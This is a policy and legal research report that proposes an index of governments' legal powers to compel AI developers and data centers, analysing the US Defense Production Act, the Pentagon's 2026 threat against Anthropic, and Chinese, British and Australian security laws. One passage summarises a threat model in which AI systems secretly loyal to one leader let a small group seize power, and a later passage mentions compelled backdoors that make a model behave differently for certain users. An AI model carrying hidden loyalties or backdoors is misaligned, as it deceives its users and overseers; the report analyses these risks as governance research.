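# Measuring governments' legal power to command domestic AI developers and data centers

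## What the indicator would measure

The indicator would measure what orders a government can legally give to domestic AI developers and data center owners. An order might require a company to hand over a model, alter it, stop offering it, or accept a state-appointed manager. The indicator would convert each country's laws into scores to allow comparison across countries and years. Most of these laws predate modern AI and do not mention it. They deal with defense production, emergencies, surveillance, trade and foreign investment, and they apply to AI companies only because their wording is broad.

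### What there is to command

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, so the boundary shifts over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based forum of companies, officials and researchers, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leaders in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

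Training a model produces its weights, a large file of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that such files can spread worldwide within hours. Other developers keep the weights and sell hosted access, where customers send requests over the internet to machines the developer controls and receive only the answers. This lets the developer refuse a customer, change the model overnight or switch it off.

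Those machines sit in AI data centers, buildings that house specialized chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating all computing facilities alike. A public supercomputer for science differs from a private cluster on which a company trains models, and both differ from a cloud region, a group of data centers that rents out computing and may hold few AI chips. A developer often rents its machines from another firm, so an order to the developer and an order to the building's owner can go to different companies. Some of the machines may also be abroad, where a domestic power over property does not help.

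What a government would need depends on what it wants to do. Hosted access is enough for ordinary work, though the developer can see and limit the use. To run the model on its own terms, perhaps in secret or against the developer's wishes, a government would need the weights, a data center and people who know how to operate both. To change how the model behaves, it would also need engineers who can retrain it. A government can stop a hosted model with an order to one company, but no government can order everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model to stop using it.

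### Where the powers come from

A constitution establishes who governs and which rights limit them. Most democratic constitutions let the executive suspend certain rights and concentrate decisions in its own hands during an emergency, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on democratic institutions. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional document and relies on statutes, court rulings and custom.

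Not every law passed by a legislature gives the government power to coerce. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicize noncompliance, but contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

A regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or agency makes, usually under authority from a statute. China governs public AI services largely through regulations. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued measures in 2023 that impose duties on providers of generative AI, including security assessments.

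A president can use an executive order to direct agencies to use powers they already have, but not to give them powers that neither the constitution nor a statute supplies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial production for national defense. Critics called that an improper use of the act, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statute remained in force, so later presidents could still try to use whatever power over AI developers it contained.

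### Latent power

The indicator would measure latent powers, which are legal powers that a government holds and could use, whether or not it ever has. A requisition statute that no minister has invoked in seventy years would count as much as one used every week.

Owning AI computing is different from having legal power over private developers and data centers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. Stanford HAI treats these as a sign of "AI sovereignty", a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. But private firms own most of the world's large AI clusters, and a government with dozens of supercomputers may still have no legal power over domestic developers. A state might also have a statute that lets it requisition all the AI computing within its borders,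 even if it owns none.

The indicator should also distinguish voluntary contracts from those a government can compel. Governments buy a great deal of AI from willing companies, which can bargain over terms, refuse a renewal or walk away. A contract is evidence of legal power only if officials could lawfully insist when the company refused, rather than having to find another supplier. The contract itself will not always show this, because some statutes allow a government to compel a company to accept a contract. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act may be one such statute.

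Governments also get their way without legal authority, through a phone call from a minister, a hint about a pending permit, or a threat. Such pressure can matter more than any statute, but the indicator excludes it because it leaves no text to code and because the gap between law and practice needs separate treatment. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on AI Governance*, which maps how states intervene in AI, lists "diffuse and informal interventions" separately from binding rules and procurement, at the levels of infrastructure, development and deployment.

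Coding a law means answering a fixed written question about it and recording the answer as a number. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) is a good precedent. It is the rulebook for a survey that uses the same infrastructure as the Varieties of Democracy index. Country experts judge whether a government could shut down domestic internet access, "independent of whether it actually does so in practice", and choose a number from 0 (it could cut no connections) to 4 (it could cut all or nearly all). They answer a separate question about how often the government does it.

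A country can therefore score 4 for capacity and still be recorded as never having used it, and a latent-power indicator has to capture such cases. The AI indicator would differ only in measuring whether the government has the legal authority, whereas the Digital Society Project's experts judge whether it has the technical means.

### Why anyone wants it

Two worries drive the interest, and they pull in opposite directions.

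*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) describes how AI could remove one of the oldest checks on would-be autocrats. Seizing or keeping power against a country's will has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police, officials and technicians, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group that controls the systems no longer needs their consent. The paper warns that developers might build AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and that a few people might have exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match. One proposed remedy is to spread strong capabilities among several independent parties.

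A head of government might not have to steal anything to gain exclusive access to a developer's AI. A statute that lets one office take over the developer, or demand changes to its model, could provide that access legally and undo the recommended dispersal. The lack of a statute would not by itself stop people who plan a coup. But they still depend, at the start, on a company's engineers and lawyers following orders, and staff who would refuse an unlawful demand may well comply with a lawful one. The legal route matters most in those early steps, before AI has replaced anyone.

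The second worry is that governments have too little power to stop a developer that has released, or is about to release, a model that helps people build weapons or that its makers cannot control. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concluded in September 2025 that no US federal agency had authority to restrict the publication of a frontier model's weights or hosted access to the model, and that Congress would have to grant that authority in unambiguous terms.

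Nine months later, as Lawfare reported in October 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Either the analysis overlooked a power or the department stretched one. Building an indicator would require answering such questions in advance from the text of the law, which is a large part of what would make it both useful and difficult to build. The legal uncertainty extends well beyond this one power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the legal pathways to a US national AI project, including nationalization of developers, as an open research question.

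A high score has to mean that a government has more legal power, not that the result is good or bad, because the same power frightens some people and reassures others. The indicator would also record the limits on that power alongside the score.

### What existing indices count

No published index codes governments' legal powers to command AI developers and data centers, though some AI indices are similar enough that a reader might mistake them for one that does.

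The World Internet Conference's report is the closest in subject. Its writing group answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. One question, under "deployment control capacity", is whether arrangements exist for "suspension, withdrawal, rollback or human takeover". "Human takeover" here means a person taking control back from an AI system, not a state taking control of a company. The coders counted only rules that explicitly address AI, and left out general cybersecurity and data-protection law. By the same principle, they would not count an emergency or requisition statute that never mentions AI.

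The scoring rule is also a problem for this purpose. Countries fall into five tiers, and under deployment control a country can reach the top two only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government with a sweeping power that it has never used can reach the third tier at best. The World Internet Conference reports that fewer than 30% of the countries have relatively stable arrangements of this kind, but that figure partly reflects which governments have acted, so it can't be used to count those that could act. None of the 130 questions covers whether a court can review an order to a developer or whether the state must compensate the owner. These choices are sensible for a report on readiness to handle AI risks, where more capacity is better, but they would be bad choices for this indicator.

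Prabhakar and colleagues take a more legal approach. They score the official documents of seven countries and the European Union, tie each score to the provision that supports it, and make no claims about enforcement. This method is worth copying, but their criteria concern how well a government's AI policy handles risk, protects people and supports innovation, and do not specifically cover powers such as seizing a data center.

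Other projects sort AI rules by legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) puts Australia under hard law and the United Kingdom under soft law. This does not show that the British government has less power over AI companies than the Australian government, because the rating covers only instruments about general-purpose AI, and a British minister seeking legal power over a developer would turn first to general security law. Counting laws is even more misleading. Stanford HAI's tally of national AI laws passed between 2016 and 2025 gives the United States 25 and China one, but few people would conclude that the Chinese government has far less power over its developers than the US government does. Stanford HAI also cautions that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

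The big global rankings measure something else again. Prabhakar and colleagues describe several of them:

- The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries with 38 indicators, including evidence of how governments carry out their policies.
- The AGILE Index rates AI governance in 40 countries on 43 indicators.
- The Government AI Readiness Index rates 195 governments on whether they can use AI for public benefit.
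- UNESCO's readiness method is a consultation inside one country at a time, meant to support policy dialogue.

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to addressing the concern about coups. Its researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Because this finding records conduct, it would not flag a government that has the legal power to command AI developers but has so far behaved well. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) rates countries on 12 metrics of alignment with democratic values. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, not governments.

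The indicator with the most similar method is unrelated to AI. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, builds an Indicator of Emergency Powers from six elements of constitutional emergency provisions, then sorts the world's emergency constitutions into six typical families. The indicator measures latent power in the strict sense, coded from legal text. However, it covers only constitutions, and a country whose constitution has almost no emergency provisions may still have an ordinary statute that lets a minister requisition a building.

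The Digital Society Project separates capacity from use, Bjørnskov and Voigt code emergency provisions from the legal text, and Prabhakar and colleagues attach a provision to every score. Nobody has combined these methods and applied them to AI companies, with general statutes included.

An indicator that did so would cover five powers:

- compelled supply, which makes a company accept government orders, serve them first, or provide its product on the government's terms;
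- compelled assistance, a duty to help police, intelligence or security services on request, for example with data, access or technical changes;
- cut-off, which stops a company from offering a model to some or all users, or shuts the company out of a market;
- takeover, which lets the state requisition property, replace or overrule managers, or run a facility itself;
- special shares, small state shareholdings with rights beyond their size, such as a veto or a board seat.

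The comparison covers the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. The United Kingdom and Australia have fewer developers to command, but both have data centers and a long history of passing broad security statutes.

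## Powers to make a developer supply its model

Of the four countries, the United States has the most detailed law of this kind, the Defense Production Act (DPA), and is the only one known to have threatened a frontier AI developer with such a law. Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the industrial needs of the Korean War. Later presidents used it for purposes from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three of the original seven titles remain. Title I contains the powers to command. Title III lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies, which they can turn down. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to gather information and the expiry clause.

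### What Title I allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to fill government orders ahead of its other customers' orders. He can require a company to accept such an order if he finds the company capable of doing the work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and for what use. To use these powers, he need only deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and he does not have to declare an emergency. The power to put orders first does not extend to contracts of employment, so engineers at a company bound by an order can still resign.

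The president must make further findings only to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Those findings are that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause hardship. An order for one company's model would probably not control a whole market, so the president could skip these findings.

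The U.S. Code's *Definitions* extend "national defense" beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Trump relied on that breadth to keep meat plants open during the pandemic in 2020, and President Biden relied on it to relieve a shortage of infant formula in 2022. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy.

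None of the definitions mentions AI, but they cover most of what a developer has. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce or use a critical technology item, and the president can make a technology critical by designating it as essential to national defense. "Facilities" include nearly all buildings and the services connected with their use, which would cover a data center and the rental of machines inside it. Weights are harder to classify. They might be a product, or technical information ancillary to the use of one, and "materials" include both.

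Congress barred the government from using Title I to compel a private person to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. This limit could matter for models with strong biology skills.

### How an order works

The Commerce Department's regulations govern most orders in practice. A rated order is a purchase order that carries a priority rating, either DO or the higher DX. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies, and having a full order book is not one. It cannot charge the government more than it would for a comparable ordinary order, or impose different terms. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but in an emergency the government can demand an answer within six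 hours.

A company may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A developer that sells only hosted access could therefore decline an order for its weights, and one with an unreleased model in internal use could decline to supply that model. But all these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can withdraw them.

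Under *Allocation Actions* (2026), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), Commerce may allocate only when rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must first write a plan that lists the suppliers, the quantities and the likely effect on civilian customers, and it must spread the burden equitably.

Commerce can then issue a set-aside, which reserves capacity for future government orders, a directive, which requires a company to do something or stop doing it, or an allotment, which caps the quantity that may go to a specific use. At an AI data center, a set-aside could reserve a share of the chips, and a directive could halt a commercial training run to free machines for military work.

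Nobody knows how far courts would let the government go. During the Korean War, it used its allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Presidents have barely used that power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses his work at length.

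A person who willfully disobeys Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order could be held in contempt.

### Gathering information

Under Title VII, the president can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and the maximum penalties are the same as under Title I (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government must keep the information secret unless the president decides that secrecy harms national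 defense.

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on this part of the DPA to require AI companies to report on their training activities, model weights and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave) results. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a model's training run. It also covered data centers, requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity.

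The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it, and the duty to report ended when President Trump revoked the order. Title VII did not change, so the indicator should give the United States the same mark for information gathering before and after the revocation.

Title VII is much less likely to give the government a working copy of a model. It allows inspection of records and property, and someone could argue that a weights file is a record. But the president may use this inspection power only to enforce or administer the DPA, a purpose that fits requiring a report about a model better than taking a copy to run.

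### The threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) and use the company's software without its agreement, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

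Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon originally accepted those restrictions. But in January, Hegseth directed in a memorandum that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Neither the contracts nor the proposed changes are public, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*, so outside lawyers had to analyze what the government might have been demanding. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes a demand for priority access from two more aggressive demands, one for the same model without the contractual restrictions and one for a retrained model.

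The government could easily defend an order for priority access, which would require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before its other customers when computing capacity ran short. Agencies regularly use rated orders to buy software and information technology, and Rozenshtein considers this power well established. Anthropic could hardly refuse such an order, but it could insist on its usual terms. If comparable customers accept the same usage restrictions, the regulations would give the Pentagon faster service but leave those restrictions in place.

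The Pentagon most likely wanted the same model without the restrictions. The government could argue that the unrestricted model is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, under a different contract. Commerce could then direct Anthropic to fill the order even though the Pentagon rejected its regular terms of sale. The government could also rely on the allocation power, since the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he sees fit.

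Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a new product that it doesn't offer to anyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favors the government.

The Commerce Department's allocation rules make the government's case weaker than that wording suggests. Commerce can allocate a service only when rated orders do not produce enough of it or would badly disrupt the economy, and other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, including xAI for classified work. Commerce must also distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers, and this order would single out one company. The rules also forbid a company to change its terms in response to an allocation order,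 and Anthropic's existing terms included the restrictions. However, the statute contains none of these rules, and Commerce could amend them.

Demanding a version of Claude retrained to remove its safety behavior would require the broadest reading of the act. The government's best argument is that the statute covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work, and that a company can be capable without already selling the item. The act's definition of services also includes developing a critical technology item. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that the act can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make.

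Baker himself disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The regulation that lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply partly supports him. So does the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to read vast powers into ambiguous statutes. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are expression, so forced retraining would violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled that question.

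Apple faced something similar in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make the company write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a statute that helps courts carry out their existing powers and does not itself authorize the government to compel production. The DPA does, so the New York ruling would help Anthropic less than it first appears to.

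A codebook question about whether the United States can compel an AI company to supply its model would therefore need at least three answers. The government can clearly compel priority access. The law is unsettled on whether it can compel a company to supply a model without usage restrictions, and the company has the better argument against having to supply a retrained model.

The government might not have needed to win any of these arguments. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic would comply with a formal order under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend it. Baker observes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". The threat also carried risks for the government. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned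 that using the act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it. Officials were also threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk while treating its technology as essential to national defense, a contradiction that Anthropic's lawyers could have used.

Anthropic refused. The government then blacklisted the company, as Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) recount, and left the legal questions about the DPA unresolved.

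### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. The act has always had a sunset clause, and Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times. A 2018 law kept it in force until September 30, 2025. The act then lapsed until November, when a new law extended it to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended it to September 30, 2026.

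The latest extension of the DPA came in a stopgap funding law and lasts as long as the stopgap does, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. On October 22, after the extension, the president invoked the DPA's financial powers to support oil production and refining, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

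A longer renewal could come through the next defense authorization act. But Congress had still not agreed on that bill in mid-November, and its prospects were uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Another short extension is possible.

The act lapsed in October 1990, but Congress renewed it the following August and backdated the renewal to October 20, 1990, leaving no gap in the law. Some provisions never expire, including the limit on compelled chemical and biological work. By its own wording, the information power continues for two years after the act ends, but a note in the Code lists the section granting it among those that terminate with the rest.

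A 1975 law also preserves the president's power to prioritize and allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. That power is a poor fit for AI models, but a president could conceivably use it to divert scarce turbines or transformers from a data center to the public grid.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 30, 2031, and rewrite parts of Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

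The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would strike the words "or appropriate" from the main test, so the president would have to deem an order necessary. It would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, and only for up to a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

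The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I, but the bill places it in the subsection on the civilian market, next to the findings about scarcity. So a demand like the Pentagon's, aimed at one developer's service, would probably still not require a declared emergency.

Another clause might weaken a developer's position by letting agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If those regulations include the exception for items a company does not supply, an agency could remove one of the best defenses against a demand for weights or a retrained model. Commerce can already override that exception, but the bill would give agencies explicit statutory support for doing so. The bill would protect AI developers mainly by removing two words, and courts might still defer to the president on what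 is necessary.

### China, the United Kingdom and Australia

China has no single counterpart to the DPA, but several of its laws create similar duties. Article 494 of the Civil Code covers state purchase orders and mandatory tasks issued for disaster relief, epidemic control or "other needs", which could include AI. Companies must sign the resulting contracts as other laws and regulations prescribe, and a company with a legal duty to accept cannot refuse a reasonable request. However, the article depends on some other rule to create that duty.

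The Emergency Response Law contains one such rule, mainly for producers of daily necessities and relief goods. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is much broader. Once the state has decided to mobilize, it can direct companies to switch to military production and impose controls on whole sectors, including information networks, a term that probably covers hosted models and cloud computing. A coder would have to give China a high score for reach in a mobilization, but its score for ordinary times would be less certain.

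The United Kingdom has no general statute that lets a minister make companies fill government orders first in peacetime. The nearest equivalent is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. These can require a person or body to perform a function, which could include meeting the government's computing needs. The government can make them only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and they lapse after 30 days unless it makes new ones. It did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

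British government departments can also use patented inventions without the owner's consent, in return for compensation, under the Patents Act 1977. This power would not help them obtain weights, which developers protect mainly by keeping them secret.

Section 67 of Australia's Defence Act 1903 obliges the owners of vehicles, vessels, aircraft and "any goods" to supply them for military purposes when an authorized officer requires it, with compensation. Chips and servers are goods, but access to a model is a service, and a weights file is hard to classify. Section 183 of the Copyright Act 1968 lets the government use copyright material for its own services without permission, provided it pays. This could protect officials who already had a developer's software from an infringement claim, but it does not oblige the developer to hand anything over.

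### Priority orders in the European Union

The EU Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a power close to an American rated order. Once the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has activated a crisis stage, the Commission can require certain chipmakers to accept and prioritize orders for crisis-relevant products. The act defines these as semiconductors, the intermediate products used to make them, and raw materials. The duty applies to factories that have a special status under the act and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public support. A data center operator might receive chips sooner because of such an order, but the Commission could not use one to make the operator supply computing.

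The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers many more industries. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed binding priority orders, but lawmakers changed these to priority-rated requests, which bind a company only if it accepts them. The requests cover crisis-relevant goods, and the act excludes semiconductors. A request to reserve cloud capacity or provide access to a model would be for a service, so the Commission would need a voluntary contract or a new power from lawmakers.

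## Duties to assist the security services

Governments use supply laws when they want to buy something. Police and intelligence agencies rely instead on laws that compel assistance, usually in secret. Legislators wrote most of these laws with telephone and internet companies in mind, but the laws can also apply to an AI developer because it too holds people's messages and runs a service over a network.

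### China's National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017, amended 2018) gives powers to the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence.

Under the general duty in Article 7, every organization and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep its secrets. The article does not specify who can invoke the duty, what form a request must take or what happens to someone who refuses.

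Article 14 allows intelligence agencies working according to law to call on organizations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "call on", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and English translations differ.

Article 16 lets officers with the proper credentials enter restricted places, question people, and examine or obtain relevant files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them requisition an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or use them with priority, and install their own equipment there. They must return the property promptly, pay for its use and compensate the owner for any loss. An agency could use article 17 to occupy part of a data center for a task, though China's mobilization law goes much further.

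Under article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work in violation of the law faces workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The article sets no fine for companies. Article 29 has similar penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Under article 27, a company can complain that an agency exceeded its powers, and whoever receives the complaint must investigate and report the result. The law does not provide for an appeal that would suspend a request.

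### The dispute over article 7

The dispute began over Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that was selling telecoms network equipment around the world. Foreign governments wanted to know whether Chinese law obliged it to spy for Beijing.

In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that cut Huawei off from federal subsidy money, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as a duty with no apparent limit on the type of help. The FCC notes that the law does not define "organization" and has no geographic limit, so it could cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. Murray Scot Tanner raised a similar concern soon after the law passed, calling its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017).

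But the FCC was deciding whether Huawei was a risk, and a regulator can treat a vague law as a risk without settling what it means. In its order, the FCC accepted that more benign readings may exist but found the danger sufficient anyway. It also relied on *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a literal reading of an English translation by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling. That report expressly does not interpret the law as part of the Chinese legal system.

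Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the FCC in May 2018. According to *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019), Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a system, and that Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests. It also argued that the intelligence law does not bind subsidiaries abroad, and that officials can demand help only for specific goals such as counter-espionage. The London firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but noted that the firm itself was not authorized to advise on Chinese law.

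Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, told Yang that the backdoor argument was "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, also told Yang that Huawei could not refuse a request because several security laws require companies to assist. No company was publicly known to have refused, other than by leaving China.

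Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote the best-known reply. His central objection, quoted by Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*, is that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state". A legal limit protects Huawei only if somebody independent can enforce it. Clarke also dismissed the argument about subsidiaries, because Chinese officials can order the parent company to direct its subsidiaries.

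Huawei then commissioned a rebuttal, which cited China's Administrative Procedure Law and millions of published cases in which firms had challenged state actions. Those cases show that firms sue the government, but not that anyone has successfully sued an intelligence agency over a secret request. At least one American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, largely supported Huawei's position, as Clarke acknowledges in a post reprinted in the blog entry *Huawei*.

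Jeremy Daum, who writes for the translation project China Law Translate, doubts in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that the drafters meant article 7 to make companies gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law punishes obstruction but not failure to help. The article's phrase "in accordance with the law" may also bring in limits from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. The law never defines "intelligence", but article 11 directs the agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers national security and has a foreign connection, which is much narrower than everything the state might want to know. Daum still thinks companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever article 7 means.

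Clarke and Daum disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Clarke's main point is about whether anyone can hold the state to the text of its law, while Daum's is about what the text says. An indicator of legal power has to start with the text, and Daum is probably right about article 7 on its own. Article 14 is the stronger basis for an order because it gives the agencies something close to a power of demand, though it is unclear whether a flat refusal counts as obstruction under article 28.

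Much of what article 7 might require was already in other statutes. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the intelligence law as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 already obliged telecoms and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption. This undercuts the claim that no law supports a backdoor, at least in terrorism cases. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security.

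The Data Security Law of 2021 is more precise than any of these. Organizations must hand over data that police or state security need for national security or a criminal investigation, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. Officials must first go through "strict approval procedures". DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* describes that condition, as it appeared in the draft, as a possible step toward limiting article 14. A coder who scored only the National Intelligence Law would give too much weight to a vague provision and miss this enforceable duty.

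### What the duty could demand of an AI lab

Part of the Huawei dispute does not apply to a domestic AI developer. A lab in Beijing or Hangzhou with servers in China cannot argue that it is a foreign subsidiary. Because it runs a service for users, duties on internet companies also fit it better than they fit an equipment maker. The kind of help it must give remains uncertain.

The duty to assist applies most clearly to user data, because chatbot conversations, uploaded documents and account details are records, which both article 16 and the Data Security Law cover. An agency that wanted to use the model itself, for example to translate intercepted messages, could ask for an account or reserved computing as "necessary support" under article 14. That would be a natural reading, but the law does not specify how much support is necessary or who pays for it. Article 25 provides compensation only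 for property losses.

Article 16 fits model weights less well. It lets officers obtain files, including weights files, but only those relevant to their task, and a model's weights are not evidence of a foreign plot. An agency that wanted its own copy to run in secret would do better to rely on article 14 and argue that it could not do its work without one. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so this matters mainly for models whose weights they have not released.

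Staff time may be the easiest thing for an agency to get. Articles 7 and 14 apply to citizens as well as organizations, so officers can approach an engineer directly, and the secrecy duty could stop the engineer from telling the company. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government body, warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help with intelligence work. If officers asked the engineer to make the model behave differently for certain users, that would be a backdoor, and Huawei's lawyers and their critics disagree about whether the law can require one.

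A codebook needs separate questions about user data, model access, weights, staff time and changes to the model, because a single question about whether companies must assist the security services would get a yes in all four countries.

### Britain's technical capability notices

Section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges the company to maintain the means of complying with warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied, so that it can provide readable messages when a warrant requires them.

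The Home Secretary can give the notice only after deciding that it is necessary and proportionate and weighing its cost and technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The company can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice and need not comply during the review. Since a 2024 amendment, however, it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the access officials already have.

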